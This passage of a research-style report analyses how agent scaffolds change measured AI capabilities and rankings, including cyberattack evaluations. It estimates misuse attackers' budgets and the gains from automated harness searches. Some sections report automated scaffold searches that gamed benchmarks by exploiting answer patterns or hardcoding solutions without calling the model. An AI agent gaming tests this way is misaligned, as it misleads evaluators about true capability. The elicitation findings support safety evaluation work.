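| GLM-5.3 | 70.3 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 68.0 | 61.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.5 | 67.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
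| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.0 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 25.9 | 34.3 |

The table covers ten models and seven scaffolds, which gives 45 pairs of models and 21 pairs of scaffolds, or 945 comparisons. In 230 of these (24%), the model that scores higher with one scaffold scores lower with the other. This reversal rate is close to the 27% implied by Hardy and colleagues' combined analysis, which used entirely separate data.

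Most of the reversals are among seven models, from GPT-5.6 Terra to Kimi-K3 in the table, whose averages are between 65.8 and 67.7. Every pair among them changes order at least once. Their reversal rate is 47%, so their order in one scaffold barely predicts their order in another. The rate among all other pairs is 5%, so their order rarely changes.

The shares of variance depend just as much on which rows and columns are included. The next table splits the variation in the average scores using the breeders' method, first for all the scores and then with some rows or columns left out.

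| Scores included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models, seven scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without Qwen, Gemma and Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

Leaving out Qwen, which collapsed in two scaffolds, makes the choice of model look dominant. Also leaving out Gemma, a consistently weak model, cuts the model's share by more than half. Dropping Nanobot, the weakest scaffold for most models, then cuts the scaffold's share from 28% to 5%. A team that happened to test Gemma and eight stronger models would therefore report that models matter most, while a team that compared only the leading models would report that scaffolds and interactions matter more.

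Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the last column reflects both interaction and chance. For the eight strongest models, scores typically differ from what the two averages predict by about 1.9 points. If the score on each task varies by 30 points from run to run, chance alone would produce differences of about 1.8 points (30 ÷ √274). Most of the apparent interaction among these models could therefore be due to chance.

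Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one shared scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points either way. If large interactions had been stable across tasks, the tailored choices should have helped more. They did raise the share of tasks completed perfectly by 2.5 to 2.7 points, so matching the scaffold to the model may matter more when partial credit doesn't count. Many dangerous capability evaluations count only full success, such as breaking into a server.

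Some interactions are too large to be noise. Qwen beats Gemma by 5.8 points in OpenCode and trails it by 26.8 in Goose. If the difference between two models varies by 40 points from task to task, its standard error is 2.4 points. Gemma's lead in Goose is then very clear, and Qwen's lead in OpenCode is reasonably clear, though it is one of many that a reader could have picked out. Yao and colleagues traced Qwen's trouble to how it selected tools and to its failure to resume work after correcting a tool call. This problem affects one pairing, and a misuse actor who ran into it would probably fix it or switch scaffolds.

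Whether the ranking changes with the scaffold also depends on the tasks. On 26 further tasks that involve images or other media, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Kimi-K3 by 42.4 points in Codex but trails it by 22.4 in OpenClaw. On the 274 general tasks, Terra leads by 1.7 points in Codex and 0.6 in OpenClaw. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, but a change of about 65 points is hard to attribute to chance.

### An experiment that would settle the question

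These studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Models of similar ability often swap ranks when the scaffold changes, though many of these swaps may also occur when the same scaffold is rerun. Large reversals also occur, usually because one model fails with a particular scaffold. However, none of the studies focuses on dangerous capabilities, and a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps could depend more on the scaffold than cleaning sales data does.

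A suitable experiment would combine the complete table in *Harness-Bench* with the repeated runs that Wang and colleagues use to separate interaction from chance. It could work as follows:

1. Choose six models by a published rule, including some that earlier tests put within five points of each other and some that are far apart.
2. Choose six scaffolds that the relevant misuse actors could obtain. They should come from several developers, so that no family of models has an advantage, and at least two should have identical tools.
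3. Run a pilot and repair outright failures, such as the software fault in Starace's experiment. Keep the scores from before the repairs as well.
4. Run every model in every scaffold on the same 200 dangerous capability tasks, three times each.
5. Calculate the reversal rate between scaffolds and the reversal rate between repeated runs in the same scaffold, using one run per score in both cases.

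The fifth step supplies the missing comparison, which is how often the leading model changes between repeats. If the leader changes in 24% of comparisons between scaffolds and 20% of comparisons between repeats, changing the scaffold has little effect on which model leads, but if the rate between repeats is only 5%, the effect is large. Both rates include the same amount of run-to-run chance, so the difference between them reflects the scaffolds.

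The design needs 21,600 runs (6 models × 6 scaffolds × 200 tasks × 3 runs each), about as many as Kapoor and colleagues made for $40,000, though long hacking tasks would cost more. Suppose the true difference between two models has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, and each model's result on a task has a standard deviation of 40 points across runs. The standard error of their difference in one scaffold is then about 3 points. The experiment could usually detect a crossover in which each model leads by nine or ten points in some scaffold, but it would miss most crossovers of three or four points. Analysts could apply the Gail–Simon test to individual pairs of models if they resampled whole tasks to estimate the standard errors.

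It would also help to report how close each pairing comes to the model's best result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) proposes a measure of this called Fit, where a Fit of 80 means that the model, in that scaffold, reaches 80% of its best observed score. Two models can change places because one's Fit drops from 100 to 95, which would matter mainly to someone compiling a leaderboard, or because it drops from 100 to 40, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

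## Whether better models depend less on their scaffold

In *Harness-Bench*, the ten-model experiment, the weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the largest swings in performance across the seven scaffolds, and its performance collapsed in two of them. If scaffolds matter less as models improve, such failures will become rarer, and the four views on test conditions will more often lead to the same verdict. The views will lead to different verdicts more often if developers train their models for particular scaffolds.

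Better models plausibly depend less on some parts of their scaffold. Scaffolds help partly by doing what the model does badly, such as planning, checking its work or recovering from a failed command. A model that does these things unprompted should score about the same in a plain scaffold as in an elaborate one. But even a very able model can't use a tool or a token budget that its scaffold doesn't provide.

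Training can also make a model more dependent on its scaffold, even as the model becomes more capable. Developers fine-tune agents on records of earlier runs, each of which took place in a particular scaffold. Along with the skill, the model learns that scaffold's tool names, its command format, and habits such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Those habits may fail in other scaffolds.

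### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR measured most of its time horizons with the ReAct or Triframe scaffold, and some readers suspected that models would do much better in commercial coding products. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, whereas METR had not tuned its two scaffolds for any model family. METR compared the two products with its own scaffolds in February 2026.

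| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Token budget per task | Developer's scaffold ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% of samples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% of samples |

METR drew many bootstrap samples from its results at random and recalculated the time horizon for each scaffold in every sample. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold came out ahead in about half the samples. For GPT-5, Triframe came out ahead in 85.5% of them, which is still not statistically significant.

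METR also read transcripts from tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. Some correct answers had been marked wrong because they contained an extra space or line break, and METR rescored those runs. Other failures were real. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

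These products mostly serve people who check on the agent as it works, but METR's tasks involve no people, which may explain part of the result. METR listed other limitations. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising as it approached 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, which had almost no effect on the preliminary time horizon. METR's versions of both products were rough, and extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately. A related model, GPT-5-Codex, might also have used Codex better than GPT-5 did. METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling could matter a great deal for a safety threshold.

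An earlier result makes that less likely. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved that report.)

The February comparison can't show a crossover, because the two models never ran in the same scaffold. METR's preliminary finding was that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a crossover is still possible, but METR gave no figures. The choice between two general scaffolds may have affected these models' performance more than the choice between a general scaffold and a commercial one.

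### One strong model among seven

*What Does a Harness Buy?* includes weaker models, so it can show whether the scaffold's effect shrinks as models improve. The tasks are 45 bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the table gives the percentage solved, averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap |
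|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 6.7 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 3.7 |

Opus 5.5, by far the strongest model, has the smallest gap. Of the three scaffolds, it scored lowest in Anthropic's own product, though by less than two tasks. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is tied for second by average score, has the largest gap, so the gap does not shrink steadily as models get stronger. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be chance, since about six of the 45 outcomes change when the same model is run again in the same scaffold.

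Two further tests fit the idea that more capable models need less help. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, and it stayed within one task of that after the researchers removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or went back to a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Turning off Qwen3.6's reasoning lowered its score in mini-SWE-agent by 11 points, which is only five tasks. It did not lower the score in the two fuller products, perhaps because they supplied some of the structure that the model's reasoning had provided.

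The gap between a model's scores in different scaffolds can also look small because the scores are close to 100%. On a larger and easier set, Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3.8-27B solved 79.3% in its best scaffold and 70.1% in its worst. Opus's gap is two points and Qwen's is nine, but Opus failed about 40% more often in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code. The odds of success were 1.4 times as high in Opus's best scaffold as in its worst, and 1.6 times as high for Qwen. The difference between Opus's two scores is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so its true gap may be smaller. Still, when a strong model solves nearly every task in every scaffold, an evaluator needs harder tasks before concluding that the scaffold no longer matters.

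One frontier model is too few to establish a trend. On GAIA, stronger models did not vary less between scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction.

### Models that do better at home

In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for Opus 4.5 than METR did. They ran six models in their own scaffold and in the toolkits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for building agents. Each model worked through ten scenarios, such as developing a board game in several stages. The table shows average scores out of 100.

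| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's toolkit, and Kimi K2 Thinking lost 12.8 in OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in the first scaffold and by 11.6 in OpenAI's, but trailed it by 17.8 in Anthropic's.

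Only Opus clearly has the home-field advantage that Li and colleagues describe. GPT-5.2 gained just 1.3 points in OpenAI's toolkit. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's toolkit, and Li and colleagues suggest that the two models' developers may have trained them for it.

The scores have no error bars. If the effect of a new scaffold had a standard deviation of 30 points across scenarios, the standard error over ten scenarios would be about 9.5 points. Opus's gain would then be about two standard errors, and it is the largest of twelve such differences, so chance could explain much of it.

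Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement with METR. In *AgencyBench*, a second model played the user and listed the requirements the agent had missed, and the agent then tried again. Anthropic's software may suit that exchange better than METR's tasks, which run without a user. Another possible explanation is that Li and colleagues' own scaffold suits Opus less well than ReAct does.

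*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training can tie a model to a scaffold. It compares four fine-tuned coding models with the two base models they were built from. Several popular training datasets consist entirely of runs from one scaffold, OpenHands, and two of the four models were trained on such runs. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that each model solved.

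| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | Mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego (trained in OpenHands) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius (trained in OpenHands) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius's score fell by 29 points when the scaffold changed from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score fell even further in OpenCode, which could not parse the commands the model wrote. Training had raised SWE-Lego's score in OpenHands from 29.0% to 52.6% but lowered its score in OpenCode from 18.4% to 8.4%. An evaluator who tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would think it nearly useless, but someone trying to misuse the model could probably fix the problem by translating its commands into a format OpenCode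 could parse.

The order of the four fine-tuned models also changes between OpenHands and Claude Code, with five of the six pairs reversing. However, the models score within five points of each other in OpenHands, and those scores are published figures, whereas Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other scaffolds themselves.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences between scaffolds to fine-tuning because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. Their argument is less convincing when the drops are measured as percentages. The base model Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego lost only 29%. Part of the fine-tuned models' wider spread therefore comes from their higher starting scores. SWE-Lego's fall below its own base model is better evidence that training did harm.

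Varied training doesn't necessarily make a model less dependent on its scaffold. Nex-N1 learned from runs in many formats and kept its score in Claude Code, but lost about half of that score in OpenCode and more than two thirds in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues had more success by training a model on 576 successful runs that included explicit plans. All of the runs came from Claude Code, but the model also improved in scaffolds it had never used. Anyone who holds a model's weights could do something similar, so a poor fit with a scaffold offers little protection once the weights are public. These models are much smaller than frontier models, whose developers may train them in many more scaffolds.

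### The same success rate at a different price

A model may solve the same number of tasks in two scaffolds but use far more tokens in one of them. Vats and Golev tested two models on the same 50 command-line tasks in each of three open-source scaffolds. Their figure for tokens per solved task includes the tokens used on failures.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
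|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used roughly 40 times as many tokens as Goose, mostly because each turn involved more text. It did not take many more turns.

A misuse actor with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper scaffold. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 0.5% chance of success in any of three scaffolds, and the attacker has $1,000. At $1 per attempt, the attacker can try 1,000 times and has a 99% chance of at least one success. At $4 per attempt the chance is 71%, and at $40 it is 12%. A capability test with one attempt per task would score the three scaffolds the same.

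However, a 40-fold difference in tokens usually means a smaller difference in cost. The scaffolds count tokens differently, as Vats and Golev acknowledge. Agents also resend most of their history at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. One provider in *What Does a Harness Buy?* charged 3.3% of the normal price for such text. If 95% of OpenCode's tokens with Qwen were repeats charged at that price and none of Goose's were, OpenCode's input would cost about three times as much per solved task.

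In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Opus 5.5 on the 45 hard tasks. For this one strong model, the choice of scaffold also made little difference to success.

Neither study establishes much about cyberattacks. Only six of Vats and Golev's tasks involved security, and each scaffold succeeded in only one or two of its twelve attempts at them.

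### Gains after release

If better models depend less on their scaffolds, they should also gain less from scaffolds that appear after their release. Earlier models gained a lot. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tools, prompts and scaffolds. Most of them improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

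Davidson and colleagues also noted that many techniques work only once a model is large enough. A scaffold that is useless to a weak model may therefore be valuable to a stronger one, which complicates the idea that better models need less help. They suggested starting protective measures before models reach the level considered dangerous, an early form of the safety margin in a worst-case rule.

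*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which reported the gap between 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, also forecast scores for January 2026. On the same test, it forecast 54% with light elicitation (two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages) and 87% with heavy elicitation. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, it forecast 55% and 66% respectively. The gap was probably smaller on Cybench because little effort had gone into eliciting performance there, not because of a limit on what better scaffolds could add.

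Ordinary product updates seem to add much less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use. Scaffolds built for a particular purpose can do better. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CyberEvolver* with four models that were already public. They compared a minimal scaffold with one that changes after failed attempts, allowing each up to 16 attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in two of their benchmarks.

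| Model | Penetration tests, minimal | Penetration tests, revised | Hacking contests, minimal | Hacking contests, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 72.7 | 39.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 35.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.4 | 66.7 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3 | 63.6 | 20.3 | 29.2 |

Across the benchmarks, the gains ranged from 5 to 39 points and averaged 13.6. Extra attempts alone would not have produced gains this large, since going from 4 to 16 attempts in the minimal scaffold added only 1.4 points.

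On the penetration tests, the weakest model gained most, and the range of the four models' scores shrank from 36 points to 12. On the hacking contests, the strongest model gained more than the two weakest in the revised scaffold, and the range grew from 19 points to 26. Fan and colleagues' results don't support a simple rule that better models gain less. There are only 33 penetration test tasks, so each is worth three points.

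A test from September 2026 suggests that a scaffold can make up for a large difference between models. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic corporate network using only commands, with no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that the 15th-ranked model matched Mythos when the firm later gave it an attack harness.

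Mythos was ranked on its test without a harness, so the ranking doesn't show that the two models would be equal if both had one. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, which gives it an interest in alarming results. Still, if strong models need less help, a test in a bare scaffold underrates weaker models the most, which are the ones a regulator is most likely to clear.

The token budget, which the scaffold enforces, seems to matter more for better models. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, newer models used large budgets better than older ones, and about 8% of the tasks could be solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Such long runs required the scaffold to condense the agents' history. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but it saw the difference between newer and older models when they used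 the same type of scaffold.

A later AISI study found that one frontier model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. METR reran Opus 4.5 with 32 million tokens and found almost no such gain. AISI acknowledges that the effect may not extend to all software tasks. More computing power seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

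At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average. The criminal group in the earlier example, with $50,000 for computing, could afford about 5,000 of them.

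## How well a few scaffolds reveal the strongest one

An attacker who can pay for thousands of runs can use some of them to try out scaffolds. Evaluators often have time to test only three or four, and they have to estimate from those how the model would do in the best scaffold. The best-known and worst-case views both depend on this estimate, which can be too high or too low. Luck inflates the highest of several noisy scores, but even that score can be too low if there is a better, untested scaffold.

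### Luck in the highest score

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of four scaffolds, and evaluators give it 50 different tasks in each. Every score has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the results might be 44%, 48%, 52% and 58%. An evaluator who reports the highest overstates the model's capability by eight points. The average overstatement is

expected excess = 1.03 × standard error = 7.3 points

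where 1.03 is the expected highest of four random draws from a standard bell curve. The model also has about a 35% chance of scoring 60% or more in at least one of the scaffolds, so a threshold of 60% would often produce a false alarm.

The excess is smaller when one scaffold really is better, because luck then rarely determines which one scores highest. With two scaffolds and the same standard error, the excess is 4 points if they are equally good and about 0.1 if one is 20 points better. Model A's 62% in the invented trial probably includes little excess, because with 200 tasks per scaffold, its lead over A's second-best score is about 2.4 standard errors.

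Running the same tasks in every scaffold also helps. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, all four scores rise together and the same scaffold still comes first. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 between scaffolds, the expected excess falls from 7.3 points to 5.1 (7.3 × √(1 − 0.5)).

Evaluators can remove the excess by choosing the scaffold on one half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the chosen scaffold's expected score in this example is 50%. However, scoring on only 25 tasks gives a standard error of 10 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some precision, although each half may select a different scaffold. The chosen scaffold may not be the best of the four, so on average the new score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the best one.

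### The scaffolds nobody tested

Running more tasks makes each score more precise but doesn't show how an untested scaffold would perform. To estimate how much better an untested scaffold might be, evaluators must assume something about how a model's true scores vary across scaffolds. Suppose those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and evaluators draw scaffolds at random.

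| Scaffolds drawn | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 20.1 |

An evaluator who tests three scaffolds would therefore expect the best score to be nine or ten points below the best score from 30. Further gains require many more scaffolds, since going from 30 to 100 adds less than four points.

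A standard deviation of eight points between scaffolds is plausible for some tests. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists public results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 81.8% in nine hand-built scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 13.9% and 35.5% in six, with a standard deviation of 7.6. The true scores probably vary somewhat less, because chance adds to the measured variation. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared standard deviation and taking the square root. For example, a measured standard deviation of 10.7 points and a standard error of 7.1 imply a true standard deviation of 8.

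The spread also depends on the model and the test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports published bug-repair scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A margin based on the older model would probably be too wide for the newer ones.

Three scaffolds are far too few to measure the spread of scores. If their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 50 points. With ten scaffolds, it runs from 5.5 to 14.6. A single bad scaffold can also distort the forecast of the best score. Haiku scored 13.9% with OpenHands, and removing that score lowers the standard deviation from 7.6 points to 3.5 and the expected best of thirty scaffolds from about 44% to 38%.

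### Why design beats random draws

People who build scaffolds look at what went wrong and fix it, so a designer may find a scaffold in ten attempts that thousands of random variations would not produce.

Lee and colleagues tested this by automating the designer's work. They gave a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold tried so far. The agent looked for the causes of failures and wrote new scaffolds. The system then tested these and added the results to the folder. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. As a control, Lee and colleagues generated the same number of scaffolds without letting the agent learn from earlier attempts.

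On a set of classification tasks, such as predicting the criminal charge from a case description, the best independent scaffold scored 44.2%. The median scaffold from the search scored 50.0%, and the best scored 56.7%. If there were about 40 independent scaffolds and their scores were normally distributed, about one in 3,000 such scaffolds would score 50.0% or higher. When the agent could see earlier code and scores but no logs, its median fell to 34.6%, close to the control's 34.0%, so the improvement seems to have come from reading the logs.

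Other papers also report large gains from searching for better scaffolds. *MemoHarness* (2026) raised a model's success rate from 60.0% to 76.7% on FinanceAgent and from 72.2% to 80.6% on Terminal-Bench. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which can return to promising earlier designs instead of always revising the latest one, gained 21.7 points over a plain scaffold on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), searches that changed more parts of the scaffold, such as its tools, retries and step limit, tended to produce larger gains. This may be because they used more computing power, which was not capped or equalised across searches.

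The most relevant result for dangerous capabilities comes from an older paper, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), which studied an attacker who divides a fixed computing budget between improving an agent and running it. Small budgets substantially raised scores on hacking exercises, particularly where the attacker could start afresh after a failure. Even basic refining of the prompts could raise scores more than making more attempts, so a test that allows repeated attempts in one fixed scaffold may still understate the risk.

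### Gains that do not carry over

An automated search picks the best of many scaffolds, so luck can greatly inflate the winner's score. The search can also fit the scaffold to quirks of the test. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. Their scaffold for Opus 4.6 reached 76.4%, only 1.7 points above one of the hand-built scaffolds the search started from. This gain is one or two tasks, which selection alone could explain.

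In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured where such gains come from. They ran three search methods on four tests with 11 models, in 25 combinations. For each improved scaffold, they built a version without the tricks that exploited the test, and they gave the original scaffold the same computing budget as the improved one. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, on average 54% of the gain came from exploiting the test and 14% from extra computing power. The 54% is a minimum, because they could only remove the tricks they found.

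In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, one search produced a 503-line scaffold for a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The success rate rose from zero to 100%, but the scaffold never called the model. Its code contained the rules for completing the chores, so the perfect score did not measure what Qwen could do.

On a mathematics test, all three search methods found the same shortcut, which was to pick the option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Such an option appeared in 21 of the 35 questions used for the search and was right every time. The shortcut also worked on the questions that Ding and colleagues had held back. With one of the scaffolds, the small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-back questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing a scaffold on half the tasks and scoring it on the rest removes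 the effect of luck, but not the effect of a pattern found throughout the test.

Some gains from searching for a better scaffold also disappear when the original scaffold gets as many attempts as the search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three models averaged 68.2% in the starting scaffold. Without correctness checks, making five independent attempts and letting the model choose one raised the average to 72.3%, while a scaffold search with the same budget lowered it to 67.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, however, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the games' length, novelty and detailed feedback. Long cyberattacks share some of these features, so the Terminal-Bench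 results on ordinary command-line tasks may understate how much a scaffold search could help with them.

The best scaffold can also change with the number of attempts. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, compared scaffolds before and after an automated search, with up to 128 attempts per task. On a legal test, the new scaffold raised a model's success rate by 25 points on the first attempt. After 64 attempts the gain was only 3 points, because the new scaffold had mainly made success more frequent on tasks that the old one could also solve within 64 attempts.

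Sometimes a new scaffold lets a model solve tasks it could not solve before. One question in Kim and colleagues' study required the model to look up a film producer. The old scaffold repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. An attacker who can easily retry gains most from a scaffold that makes new tasks solvable, while one who gets a single attempt also gains from better reliability. Evaluators therefore need to set the number of attempts before looking for the strongest scaffold.

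### When a fault looks like an interaction

If a broken scaffold harms some models more than others, its scores look like a model-by-scaffold interaction. This happened when a software fault spoiled only Claude's runs on GAIA. Gringras traced a clear case in the study of six models in four configurations. That study tests safety behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but the same kind of fault could occur in tests of either.

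Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Map-reduce, the scaffold with the 7.3-point fall in safety, usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras recorded the text each copy of the model received in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers for multiple-choice options appeared in half of the questions entering the splitting step, but in at most 4% of the inputs to any one copy.

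Gringras then put the options back and reran 200 questions about bias and truthfulness with five of the models. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce, options lost | Map-reduce, options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5 | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0 | 50.5 | 70.5 |
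| Llama 4 | 79.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for the first four models and none for Llama 4. (An earlier summary by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave the range as 40% to 89%.) The repair also included an instruction for the copies to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

Repairing the formatting fault also removed much of the apparent interaction between model and scaffold. Map-reduce lowered the models' scores by 7.5 to 30.5 points when the options were lost and by 1.5 to 10.5 points once they were restored, so the spread between models fell from 23 points to 9. Llama 4's rise in the rankings was mostly due to the fault. It came last when asked directly, but in the faulty scaffold it overtook both Mistral and DeepSeek, leading DeepSeek by 21 points. After the repair it was behind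 Mistral again and led DeepSeek by one point, or two questions out of 200.

### Checks for a faulty scaffold

Reading transcripts is the most useful check, and evaluators need to read both the input and output of each model call. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks on a test of factual knowledge. The scoring code took a single capital letter as the answer, so it recorded a long reply beginning "I can determine that" as option I. One framework produced long replies, while the other mostly gave single letters. Correcting the code cut the gap to 15 points. Reading the raw replies exposed the error after repeating the analysis with different statistical choices had failed to do so.

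A normal-looking average can hide a fault. Map-reduce changed the average score on a set of factual questions by only 0.8 points, yet 31% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Comparing results task by task would reveal these switches. Evaluators should also confirm which model answered. Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

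When evaluators find a fault, they should repair it and rerun every model on the same tasks, including models that seemed unaffected. Dropping only the failed runs can leave an easier set of tasks for the affected models. Publishing the scores from before and after shows how much of the apparent interaction the repair removed. Any interaction that remains could still come from an undetected fault.

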